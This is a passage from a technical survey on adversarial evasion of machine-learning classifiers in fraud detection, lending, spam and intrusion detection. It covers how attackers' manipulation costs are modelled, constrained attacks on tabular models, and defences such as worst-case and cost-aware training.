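Feature-space attacks are also much faster to run. Pierazzi and colleagues needed about a month to run all their experiments on real apps, although the search through feature vectors took almost no time. Tong and colleagues used only 40 malicious files when retraining with EvadeML, partly to save time. A defender could instead train on vectors, keep conserved features fixed, and use the slow attacks only to test the finished model. The PDF results support this approach, although EvadeML still got 13% of the test files past SL2013. The approach may be harder to apply to fraud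 detection, because Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for yes-or-no features and suspect that conserved features are harder to find among continuous ones, such as amounts and times.

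## How manipulation costs are modelled and whether defenders can know them

Melo and colleagues took their payment-fraud prices from expert interviews and called them illustrative. Most work on strategic classification assumes that the designer knows everyone's costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, object that this assumption removes most of the difficulty. In the credit-score example, a bank that knows a point costs 2 dollars can raise its cut-off by exactly 50 points and make no mistakes. If the bank has to guess the price, the task is much harder, and it must first decide what form the cost function takes.

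### Six forms of cost function

In this table, δᵢ is the change in feature i, and the other letters are prices that the modeller chooses.

| Form | Cost of a change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | sum of cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) over all features | A new email address for $1 and a new device for $5 cost $6 together |
| Direction-dependent | sum of uᵢ × increase + dᵢ × decrease | Gaining a follower costs 2 cents and losing one costs nothing |
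| Linear | max{0, sum of vᵢδᵢ} | With v = (2, 1), raising both features by 1 costs 3 |
| Quadratic | ½ × sum of Cᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs i, j | With one feature and C = 2, a change of 1 costs 1 and a change of 3 costs 9 |
| Interval | sum of pᵢ over the changed features, with each δᵢ inside its interval | For $5, a feature can move by anything from −1 to +2 |
| Rewriting rules | sum of the prices of the rules applied, each subject to a condition | For $5, a feature between 0 and 10 can fall by up to 1 |

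Additive costs make an attack easy to compute because the cost of each edit doesn't depend on the attacker's other edits. For the same reason, they can't represent cases where making several changes together costs less than making each separately, as when buying one new stolen card resets many running totals. Direction-dependent costs are a special case of additive ones and have the same limitation. Kireev and colleagues also let the cost in each direction vary with the source input, so that the same change can cost one person more than another.

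Under a linear cost, lowering one feature can offset the cost of raising another. With cost weights v = (2, 1), lowering the first feature by 1 and raising the second by 2 costs −2 + 2 = 0. If a classifier gives both features a weight of 1, this move raises the score by 1, and anyone can repeat it until they pass. Only a classifier whose weights are exactly proportional to v is safe from such moves. Levanon and Rosenfeld describe linear costs as unstable for this reason, and Hardt and colleagues added a quadratic term when they tested their own algorithm.

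*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) uses the quadratic form, which can make changing two features together cost less than changing them separately. Suppose C has an entry of 2 for each of two features and −1 for the link between them. Changing either feature by 1 costs 1, and so does changing both by 1. The quadratic form also makes responses easy to predict. If a rule pays 3 cents per phone call and C is 0.5, people make 3/0.5 = 6 extra calls. However, it assigns the same cost to a change and its reverse, and very small changes cost almost nothing, so it models fixed fees poorly. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's costs include the square root of this expression (without the ½), which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance.

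In the interval model of Calzavara and colleagues, all features share one budget. The model can reproduce L0 and L-infinity limits, and it can also mix the two. For example, an interval of [0, 0] fixes an applicant's date of birth, while an unlimited interval lets them change their email address freely. The model can't reproduce an L1 or L2 limit, because a short move within an interval uses as much of the budget as a long one.

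The form of a cost model often reflects what an algorithm can handle. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues requires separable costs, and intervals suit decision trees because trees only compare features with thresholds. A form chosen for convenience may poorly describe the costs people actually face.

### Rules with conditions

*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) models an attacker as a budget and a list of rewriting rules. Each rule specifies a feature, the values that feature must have for the rule to apply, the range of permitted changes, and a cost. The attacker can apply rules in any order and more than once.

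In their example, a decision tree checks whether the second feature is at most 10 and, if so, whether the first is at most 5. It labels the input (6, 8) as −1 because 6 is more than 5. The attacker has a budget of 10 and two rules:

- For 5, lower the first feature by up to 1 if it is between 0 and 10.
- For 4, raise the second feature by up to 1 if it is between 5 and 10.

Applying the first rule once turns (6, 8) into (5, 8), which the tree labels +1, and leaves 5 of the budget unused. The second rule doesn't help, because the budget allows only two applications. These raise the second feature to 10, which still passes the tree's first check. With a budget of 12, the attacker could apply the rule three times, raising the feature to 11 and sending the input down the other branch of the tree.

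Applying a rule repeatedly makes a long move cost more than a short one, which intervals with a fixed cost cannot do. But each rule's condition depends only on the feature the rule changes, so a rule cannot lower the cost of a new job title for someone who has already changed employer. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese's analysis also accepts an attacker written as an arbitrary program, which could include such reductions.

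None of these forms deals well with a cost that the manipulator pays once and spreads over many attempts. Suppose a fraudster buys software for $500 that imitates different phones. The software costs 50 cents per payment if the fraudster makes 1,000 payments with it, but $50 per payment if the bank blocks the scheme after ten. The cost per payment therefore depends on how good the detector is, whereas a cost function c(x, x') depends only on the two versions of one input.

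### Lower bounds and what they cost

Kireev and colleagues expect attackers to know their own costs but accept that defenders may not. They argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on those costs. Any change a fraudster can afford at the true costs is also affordable at lower ones, so a model that withstands every change affordable at the lower costs also withstands every change affordable at the true ones. Their training method uses the same reasoning when switching devices costs $2 or $5 depending on the new device, and treats every switch as costing $2.

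Zero is always a valid lower bound on the cost of manipulating a feature, but assuming it forces the model to ignore that feature. Kireev and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy by setting every manipulable feature to zero in training and testing. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | All features | Without manipulable features | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5 | 77.3 | 56.6 |
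| Card fraud | 75.5 | 68.5 | 50.0 |
| Home loans | 68.0 | 55.6 | 50.1 |

The caution barely lowers performance on the Twitter bot data. On the fraud data it lowers performance by 7 points, although only three features are manipulable. On the loan data, where 28 of 33 features are manipulable, the model does little better than guessing.

A better cost estimate lets the model keep using features that are costly to change, but the estimate has to be reasonably close to the true cost. When Kireev and colleagues trained fraud detectors to resist attackers with a budget of 30, accuracy fell so far that dropping the three features would have been better. Overestimating costs leaves the model vulnerable, because halving every price has the same effect as doubling the attacker's budget. A model trained against a budget of 10 left large profits to attackers who could spend 1,000.

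### When a low estimate backfires

The lower-bound argument works for fraud because honest cardholders don't have to alter their payments. A bank that underestimates fraudsters' costs may block more honest customers than necessary, but it doesn't let more fraud through. Lending is different if the bank's rule relies on qualified applicants raising their scores.

Suppose a loan is worth $100 to each applicant, and the bank assumes that raising a score by one point costs $2 when it actually costs $4. The bank sets its cut-off at 650, expecting everyone with a true score of 600 or more to reach it. But applicants can afford only 25 points, so the bank rejects every qualified person with a true score below 625. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that a deliberately low cost estimate can fail in this way because some manipulation corrects errors that the classifier would otherwise make.

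Overestimating how freely people can change their features can make a classifier much less accurate. In a simulation by Levanon and Rosenfeld, people could change their two features only along a curve. A classifier that assumed they could change them in any direction was 52% accurate, while one that ignored manipulation was 89% accurate.

A small error in estimating manipulation costs can make half of a bank's lending decisions wrong. Suppose a loan is worth $100 to each applicant. Half the applicants have a score of 601 and would repay, while the other half have 599 and would not. If raising a score costs $2 a point, a cut-off of 650 separates the groups perfectly, because the first group pays $98 to reach it and the second would have to pay $102. If a point actually costs $2.05, the first group would have to pay $100.45, so nobody raises their score and the bank rejects everyone. If a point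 costs $1.95, the second group can also reach the cut-off for less than $100, so everyone gets a loan. In both cases, half the bank's decisions are wrong.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove a general result of this kind for linear classifiers. For any two different cost matrices, however similar, and any ε between 0 and ½, there is a population for which each cost has its own perfect classifier, but every classifier that is perfect under the first cost misclassifies a share ε of people under the second. Every classifier that is perfect under the second cost misclassifies a share 1 − ε under the first. When ε = ½, a designer who assumes the wrong cost does no better than chance.

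The proof chooses the population to do as much damage as possible, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also consider a more ordinary case, in which each class follows a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Their formula for the additional error is

> Φ(m) − ½ [Φ(m − e) + Φ(m + e)].

Here m is the distance from each class's centre to the midpoint between the classes, and e is the designer's error about how far manipulation will move people towards acceptance, both in standard deviations. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. If m is 2, a designer who knows the costs gets 2.3% of decisions wrong. An e of 0.1 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but an e of 1 raises the error rate to 8%, and an e of 2 to 25%.

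Small errors about distance are therefore fairly harmless in this case, but a small error about price can cause a large one about distance if the feature is cheap. Someone with $100 to spend can move a feature 10 units at $10 a unit and 9.9 units at $10.10. If the feature costs 10 cents a unit, the same ten-cent error cuts the distance from 1,000 units to 500. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also show examples in which the additional error grows rapidly towards 50 percentage points as the number of features increases.

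### Planning for a range of costs

Their remedy is to replace the single estimate with a set C of plausible costs and choose the classifier that does best in the worst case:

> minimise over f the maximum over c in C of the average loss when people respond at cost c.

Suppose the bank knows only that a point costs between 2 and 4 dollars, and scores are evenly spread. A cut-off of 650 makes no mistakes at 2 dollars, but at 4 dollars it wrongly rejects people across a 25-point band. A cut-off of 625 makes no mistakes at 4 dollars, but at 2 dollars it wrongly accepts people across a 25-point band. A cut-off of 637.5 makes mistakes at both prices, but the band is never wider than 12.5 points.

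A linear classifier's loss depends on costs only through the largest amount by which manipulation can raise a score, which is the greatest distance people can move within the cost bound times the dual norm of the weights. Finding the worst cost therefore requires searching over a single number instead of every possible cost, which would be slow. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give two training algorithms that approach the best worst-case loss, with a gap that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps.

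Levanon and Rosenfeld had earlier tried worst-case training on synthetic data. People's true costs were a quarter of the system's estimate, and because these costs were quadratic, people could move twice as far as the estimate implied. A classifier that used the estimate was 74% accurate. One trained for a range of costs that included the true one reached 91%, and one given the true cost was close to 100%.

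The guarantee holds only if C contains the true cost, and even then the lowest achievable worst-case error may be high. If half the applicants score 599 and half 601, no single cut-off separates the two groups at both $1.95 and $2.05 a point, so a bank that considers both prices possible cannot rule out misclassifying half the applicants.

### Measuring costs in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues estimated manipulation costs by paying people to manipulate. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps that score applicants partly by how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it inferred about them. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi.

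The experiment had three parts:

1. In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour, which gave a baseline.
2. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings. The researchers estimated costs from the size of the response.
3. Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. Chance decided whether an ordinary rule or a cost-aware one judged them, and whether they saw the rule.

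To imitate what people might learn over time, the researchers used focus groups to find the best ways to manipulate each behaviour and discussed such methods with every participant.

Texting was by far the easiest behaviour to change. Offering one US cent per text raised the number sent by about 24.5 a week, whereas offering one cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. The estimated cost coefficient was 0.591 for outgoing calls and 0.035 for outgoing texts, so the same payment would change the number of outgoing texts about 17 times as much as the number of outgoing calls. Incoming texts and calls were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones, and measures of variation, such as the standard deviation of call length, were harder to manipulate than averages. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy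 as someone at the 10th.

The ordinary income rule took 0.395 cents off a person's payment for every text they sent. The cost-aware rule cut this to 0.107 cents and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls. The table shows each rule's typical error in the weekly payment, in dollars (root mean squared error). The average payment was about $3.

| Trait and treatment | Ordinary rule | Cost-aware rule |
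|---|---|---|
| Income, rule hidden | 3.24 | 3.23 |
| Income, rule shown | 3.87 | 3.66 |
| Three traits together, rule hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Three traits together, rule shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Across all three traits (income, intelligence and phone activity), showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. The cost-aware rule, when shown, had an error only 8% higher than the hidden ordinary rule. Knowing the costs thus greatly reduced the error added by disclosing how the system worked.

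The evidence has limits. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so neither rule was accurate to begin with. The income comparison has fewer than 100 weekly observations per combination of rule and treatment. Across the three traits, the cost-aware rule also did better when people couldn't see the rule, possibly because its weights were all smaller, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to manipulation. The quadratic form allows for joint discounts, but the estimates for pairs of behaviours were so noisy that the researchers set them all to zero. These figures are from the 2020 version of the paper, which Björkegren and colleagues have since revised, most recently as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

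Few organisations could run such an experiment, so the researchers also asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict the responses. The costs implied by these predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs but were generally too low. Underestimating costs is safer than overestimating them for a fraud detector, but not for a lender that relies on qualified applicants raising their scores.

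### Learning costs from responses

A designer can also estimate costs by watching how people respond to a classifier in use. Suppose the bank sets its cut-off at 650 and finds that nobody has a score between 600 and 650, although many people used to. The gap shows that people can afford to raise their scores by up to 50 points to reach the cut-off. If a loan is worth $100 to them, each point costs $2.

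Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld describe several methods that learn over a series of classifiers in this way. The strategic perceptron of Ahmadi and colleagues, for instance, makes a limited number of mistakes even if it starts without knowing the cost of changing each feature. Such guarantees apply to the series as a whole, so individual rounds can still go badly. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld argue that this is unacceptable where a single bad round does serious harm, or where experimenting on people would be unethical, as it might be with school tests.

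A simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how standard methods can fail illustrates how large the errors can be in early rounds of retraining. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.27 when nobody manipulated and 3,961 when people did. Retraining it on their responses reduced the error to 626, then to 8.4 and 4.4 in the next two rounds, and to 1.96 after 1,000 rounds. A rule that accounted for the true costs of manipulation had an error of 1.94 from the start. When the designer retrained only on the latest responses, the rule never stopped switching between high and low weights on the feature easiest to manipulate, much like the spam filters of Dalvi and colleagues.

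A rough estimate of costs avoided the worst of this. When the designer's estimates were twice the true costs and ignored all links between features, the error was 10.8 in the first round and fell to 2.5 after two rounds of retraining. Under the simulated rule, like the one in Kenya, payments rose or fell gradually with behaviour, so a small mistake about people's responses led to a small mistake in the payment. The finding that tiny mistakes can be ruinous concerns decisions with a cut-off, where a small mistake can reverse the decision for everyone close to it.

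### Costs that change

Cost estimates can also go out of date, sometimes because the classifier changes the costs. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of US colleges that made entrance tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand for test preparation fell in the following years, and so did its price, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A college's choice of criteria in one year therefore affects what it costs applicants to meet its criteria in the next.

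Worst-case training still gives a valid guarantee after such a change if the new costs are within the set that the designer allowed for. Alhanouti and colleagues go further and let the set depend on the classifier. Their college knows this year's costs and has only a range for next year's, so it solves

> minimise over f [ this year's loss + maximum over next year's possible costs of (minimum over f′ of next year's loss) ].

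The inner minimum reflects the college's freedom to choose a new classifier f′ once it learns next year's costs.

They tested the idea on simulated applicants whose test scores and extracurricular activities were based on US data. The table gives results per 100 applicants for a college that anticipates its effect on costs and one that ignores it.

| | Anticipates the effect | Ignores the effect |
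|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Wrong decisions, second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Qualified applicants who manipulate, first year | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| All applicants who manipulate, second year | 2.5 | 18.3 |

The first college made slightly more errors at first and far fewer later, because its first classifier raised manipulation costs in the second year. Qualified applicants in the first year bore much of the burden, since more than twice as many of them had to manipulate.

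These results depend on the assumed link between a criterion's weight and the cost of manipulating it. In the simulation, giving a criterion more weight allows that cost to fall further the next year. But the price of test preparation fell after colleges gave tests less weight. A college that assumed the wrong direction for this link could lower the cost of manipulation while trying to raise it.

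Some defenders can influence costs more directly. Levanon and Rosenfeld give the example of a bank whose credit model counts an applicant's credit cards. If the bank also issues cards, it can make that feature harder to manipulate by changing its card fees or eligibility conditions. In a synthetic test, a system that could adjust costs within limits was 97% accurate, compared with 72% for one that treated them as fixed.

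## Whether domain rules protect models on tabular data

Some changes are impossible however much an attacker spends. A loan applicant can't alter their date of birth, and their total debt has to equal the sum of their debts. Tabular data can obey hundreds of such rules, but most of the evidence suggests that they don't restrict attackers enough to protect a model. Attacks that ignore the rules often fail, but attacks designed to follow them usually succeed.

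### Kinds of rule

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, work with four kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example from lending |
|---|---|
| Fixed feature | The applicant's date of birth cannot change |
| Range | Age lies between 0 and 120 |
| Type | The number of credit cards is whole, and employment status comes from a fixed list |
| Relation | Total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt |

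One of the datasets, LCLD, holds 1.2 million loans made through Lending Club. Its domain rules hold fixed 19 features that the lender controls, keep each feature within its range in the training data, and require ten relations between features, seven of them nonlinear.

### Repairs and penalties

Suppose an applicant has $10,000 of mortgage debt and $5,000 of card debt, for a total of $15,000. An attack that treats the columns as independent might lower the card debt to $3,000 and the total to $12,000. No real applicant could have this record, because the two debts add up to $13,000.

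An attack can repair the record by changing the total to $13,000. This may undo some of the attack's effect, since the total has now fallen by $2,000 instead of $3,000. This kind of repair suits rules that are equations, because the other columns determine the correct value.

The alternative is to penalise violations. The attack then looks for the altered record x' that maximises

> loss(f(x'), y) − sum of penalty(x', r) over every rule r.

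The penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation, which is $1,000 in the example. Penalties also work for inequalities, but they don't guarantee a valid record. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) gives each rule its own weight and increases it while the rule remains broken.

### Evidence that rules protect

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, argue that rules make models more robust. They learned the rules from data with an algorithm that starts from a large set of possible rules and deletes any that a genuine record breaks. For example, if no connection in the data combines the UDP protocol with the remote-login service SSH, the algorithm keeps a rule against that combination. Very specific rules would forbid everything except the training records, so they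 used the most general ones, which restrict the attacker least.

One study tested two small datasets, one of network connections with 11 features and one of phishing pages with 10. Up to 82% of the examples produced by PGD, the standard norm-bounded attack, broke at least one rule. A constraint solver then searched for valid versions by changing up to a fifth of the features. The solver failed on about 40% of the phishing examples, and the model classified many of the repaired examples correctly. Enforcing the rules raised accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

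Much of this protection arose because PGD changes many features at once, which gives it many chances to break a rule. Sheatsley and colleagues also designed an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could make almost all of them valid.

Learned rules can also be wrong. When the algorithm learned rules from the training data alone, 1.7% of the network test records violated them, although these records were genuine. One learned rule described how a certain type of network scan spreads its errors across destinations. That pattern may only reflect how past attackers behaved, and a new attacker could behave differently. Enforcing such a rule in a test makes the model look safer than it is, while leaving out a real rule makes it look more vulnerable.

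### An attack built around the rules

The Constrained Adaptive Attack of Simonetto and colleagues has two stages. The gradient stage, CAPGD, adapts PGD by penalising violations of the domain rules and, after each step, adjusting the record so that any equations among the rules hold again. It runs from both the original record and a random point nearby, and halves its step size when progress stalls.

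If CAPGD fails on a record, the attack switches to an evolutionary search called MOEVA. MOEVA keeps a population of altered versions of the record, combines and mutates them over 100 generations, and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few rules. Running the gradient-based CAPGD first makes the attack up to five times faster than MOEVA alone.

On the loan data, CAPGD cut one neural network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%. An earlier gradient attack, CPGD, also penalised violations but left the accuracy of all five networks tested unchanged under the same rules, so relying on it would have made the rules seem protective. CAPGD's repair step mattered most on this dataset. Without it, another network, TabNet, kept 30.4% accuracy under attack instead of 6.3%.

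Simonetto and colleagues ran the full attack on four datasets, with an L2 limit of 0.5. They attacked only the records whose class an attacker would want to hide, such as phishing addresses and bad loans, and counted an attack as failed if the altered record broke a domain rule. The table shows the percentage of these records classified correctly, with ordinary training before each arrow and adversarial training with PGD examples after it.

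| Dataset | No attack, ordinary training | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 92.5–94.4 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 |
| Loans | 66.4–69.5 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 0.4 → 0.0 |
| Botnet traffic | 95.1–97.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 94.0 → 97.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
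| Intensive-care deaths | 72.3–79.7 | 45.9 → 65.1 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 50.3 → 52.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

Adversarial training helped in most cases, but on unaltered loan data it cut STG's accuracy to 15.6% and TabNet's to zero. TabNet's good results elsewhere may be misleading because the figures cover only one class, so a network that flagged nearly everyone would score well. After adversarial training, TabNet identified 98.4% of the patients who died, up from 79.7%, but this may be partly because it predicted death more often.

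The same researchers built TabularBench, a benchmark that applies this attack to deep learning models for tabular data and discards altered records that break the domain rules. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the deep learning models tested in TabularBench were vulnerable.

### Search effort on the botnet data

Rules alone cannot explain why four of the five networks tested on the botnet dataset withstood the attacks, although the dataset looks like the best case for protection by rules. It has 360 rules, including a maximum packet size and a ban on reducing the number of connections, and 324 of its 756 features are fixed. CAPGD failed against every network, but MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero under the same rules that applied to the other four.

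RLN and VIME had resisted the attack only because it searched too little. Their accuracy fell below 40% when Simonetto and colleagues doubled the search to 200 generations, and to zero at 1,000. TabTransformer and STG still resisted. Raising the distance limit from 0.5 to 5 made much less difference on this dataset. The largest drop in accuracy was TabTransformer's, from 95.3% to 86.5%.

On the other datasets, distance usually mattered more. A larger distance limit lowered accuracy in 16 of all 20 combinations of dataset and network, while a longer evolutionary search did so in only four. For example, STG's accuracy on phishing addresses fell from 58.0% at a limit of 0.5 to zero at a limit of 5.

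Even this attack misses some evasions. TabTransformer's measured accuracy on the loan data rose from 2.2% at a limit of 1 to 7.1% at a limit of 5, but true robust accuracy cannot rise with the limit, because a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does. A better search might therefore also defeat the two networks that resisted the attack on the botnet data.

### Mined rules and reusable changes

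Writing rules by hand takes knowledge of the field, so some attacks extract them automatically. CaFA (Cost-aware Feasible Attack) mines a table for denial constraints, rules that forbid certain combinations of values. It alters a record with a version of PGD and then uses a solver to find a valid record nearby. Its "cost" refers to how many features change and by how much, not to what an attacker would pay. According to Djilani and colleagues, CaFA produces more valid evasions than earlier attacks, with fewer and smaller changes. But they could not use it on their own loan, phishing and hospital data, because the mining step cannot handle so many constraints.

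Nishad and colleagues provide further evidence that attacks succeed once they account for the domain rules. On loan data, with an L2 limit of 0.4, their penalty-based attack found valid evasions for 45.2% of records, while PGD found none. With a larger search, MOEVA reached 69.4% and their own attack reached 56.6%.

They also looked for a single change that would work on every record, so that an attacker wouldn't have to compute a new one each time. The best one they found worked on only 2.9% of unseen loan records, but on 75.4% of records in a dataset of network traffic from medical devices. Rules may therefore make reusable changes hard to find in lending, even when an attacker can alter many applications individually.

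### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on synthetic tables. A bank, for example, gives the model a new loan application along with past loans and their outcomes, which are called the context. The model predicts the new loan's outcome without further training. Djilani and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the Constrained Adaptive Attack. Their attacker knows the model's weights and its context.

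Both foundation models were vulnerable. On loan data, the attack cut TabPFNv2's accuracy from 59.7% to 9.0% and TabICL's from 59.6% to 10.2%. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, fell to 10.3%, while STG kept 52.6%. An attacker may not need access to the foundation model, since evasions designed against VIME reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% on the same data, close to the 9.0% under direct attack.

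Djilani and colleagues compared two defences. One is adversarial training in its usual form, which adjusts the model's weights. The other leaves the weights alone and alters the context:

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the records in one part, using the other four as context.
3. Replace those records with the altered versions, keeping their correct labels.
4. Repeat for the other parts, for up to 20 rounds. Each attack starts from the original records so that the changes don't accumulate.

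The table shows accuracy in percent. The last three columns give results under the full attack.

| Dataset and model | No attack | No defence | Adjusted weights | Altered context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 41.2 |
| Loans, TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 20.4 | 39.6 |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 25.2 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| Phishing, TabICL | 96.7 | 20.2 | 22.6 | 75.6 |
| Intensive care, TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
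| Intensive care, TabICL | 75.5 | 30.5 | 32.2 | 54.7 |

Altering the context worked much better than adjusting the weights and barely changed accuracy when there was no attack. The best adversarially trained specialised networks were still more robust, with TabTransformer reaching 69.9% on loans.

How well the defence works also depends on the attack used to build it. When Djilani and colleagues altered the context using only the attack's gradient stage, TabPFNv2 scored 94.7% on phishing data against that stage but 25.9% against the full attack, about the same as with no defence.

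### Rules applied too late

The attacks with the best results so far use the model's gradients. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that only submit records and observe the model's outputs. The target was a network intrusion detector based on decision trees, with two numerical and two categorical features.

HopSkipJump, an attack developed for images, changed the detector's classification of 81.8% of records when the domain rules were not enforced. Many of the altered records were invalid. Entries that should have been 0 or 1, to show whether a connection was in a certain state, reached 247,739. When Silva and colleagues rounded the results and forced each categorical feature to take exactly one value, the rate fell to 42.9%.

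This drop of about half may overstate how much the rules protect the model, because the clean-up came only after the attack had finished, so HopSkipJump could not take the rules into account. A2PM, an attack that keeps to plausible intervals and valid categories from the start, changed the model's answer on 89.2% of records. It took 0.17 seconds, compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump.

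The test covers one model and four features, and its rules concern only types and categories. They don't ensure that an intrusion still works after the attack changes the connection's protocol, so the 89.2% figure may overstate the real danger.

### What a norm limit leaves unmeasured

Studies often enforce only some domain rules. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 addressed whether altered records were feasible. Thirty-three kept certain features fixed, 38 enforced ranges or types, and 28 enforced relations between features, but only 13 did all three. Some attacks rely on generative models to produce realistic records instead of checking rules, but the review cites a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models can be invalid.

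Even a complete set of rules determines only which records are possible, not which ones are worth an attacker's effort. Most studies use a norm to decide this. Of the 53 studies, 34 build an Lp norm into the attack's objective. The Constrained Adaptive Attack and the attack by Nishad and colleagues both have L2 limits, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) runs CaFA within an L-infinity limit.

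Suppose a bank scales incomes between $0 and $200,000 to run from 0 to 1. Adding $20,000 to an applicant's income then has a length of 0.1, although it may require a forged payslip. Changing the loan's stated purpose from a holiday to home repairs costs the applicant nothing but has an L2 length of about 1.41, as does a fraudster's switch of device. A test that limits changes to a length of 0.5 would include the income change and exclude the change of purpose, even though both obey the domain rules.

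Robust accuracy under a norm limit therefore doesn't measure how many evasions an attacker could afford, or how many would be profitable. It also doesn't measure how much money the defender would lose, since an error on a $500 loan counts as much as one on a $50,000 loan. Dyrmishi and colleagues point to one exception, a credit-scoring study that measured an attack's success by how much money the bank lost.

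## Whether training against norm-bounded changes protects against priced ones

Adversarial training with a norm limit is attractive because the software already exists and nobody has to estimate what each change costs an attacker. But the limit may be too tight on features that are cheap to change, which leaves the model vulnerable to larger changes in them, or too loose on expensive ones, which reduces accuracy unnecessarily.

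*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, illustrates the problem with four data points. The numbers below reproduce the pattern in its figure. A spam filter has to separate two spam links from two ordinary ones by splitting a single feature at a threshold.

| Link | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam A | 1 | 1.5 |
| Spam B | 6 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary C | 5 | 2.5 |
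| Ordinary D | 6 | 2.5 |

A defender who assumes an L-infinity limit of 1 will avoid feature 2, because the spammer could raise its value for both spam links from 1.5 to 2.5, past any useful threshold. Splitting feature 1 at 3 looks safer. This split misclassifies B, but the spammer can move A only as far as 2, so accuracy is 75% with or without an attack.

Now suppose feature 1 is cheap to raise, so the spammer can add 3 to it, while feature 2 is expensive, so the spammer can change it by only 0.25. Link A reaches 4 and evades the filter, whose accuracy falls to 50%. Splitting feature 2 at 2 would have classified all four links correctly, even under attack.

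### Growing trees under cost limits

Chen and colleagues use this idea to train decision trees, which many fraud and malware detectors use in large groups. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating limits how far the feature can move in that direction, for example to 12%, 6%, 3% or 0% of its range. These limits form a box with unequal sides around every input.

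An ordinary tree-building algorithm tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that best separates the classes. The cost-aware algorithm also finds which training examples could cross each threshold. If a feature can rise by 0.06 and fall by 0.03, a threshold of 0.50 leaves every example between 0.44 and 0.53 uncertain. Twenty uncertain examples can be arranged on the two sides in more than a million ways, so the algorithm approximates the worst arrangement by taking the examples one at a time and putting each on the side that makes the split worse. It then keeps the split that best separates the classes after these placements.

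They tested the method on spam links posted on Twitter, using 25 features, some harder for spammers to change than others. Spammers can easily register new domain names, for instance, but have little control over the distances between their hacked servers. A solver found the exact lowest-cost evasion for each link. On the cost scale below, moving a feature of negligible cost across its whole range costs 1.

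| Training | Accuracy (%) | Ordinary links flagged (%) | Average cost of cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38 | 0.89 | 0.010 |
| L-infinity limit of 0.03 | 96.59 | 5.49 | 0.080 |
| L-infinity limit of 0.05 | 94.51 | 7.27 | 0.133 |
| L-infinity limit of 0.10 | 91.89 | 11.96 | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, four price levels | 96.54 | 4.09 | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, three price levels | 97.82 | 2.65 | 0.104 |

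Cost-aware training made evasion up to 10.6 times as expensive as ordinary training did. Both cost-aware models in the table were also more expensive to evade than the model trained with the smallest norm limit, and they raised fewer false alarms. But the models trained with the two larger norm limits were more expensive to evade than any of the 19 cost-aware models. Norm-bounded training therefore did protect against priced changes, but it also made the models flag 7% to 12% of ordinary links.

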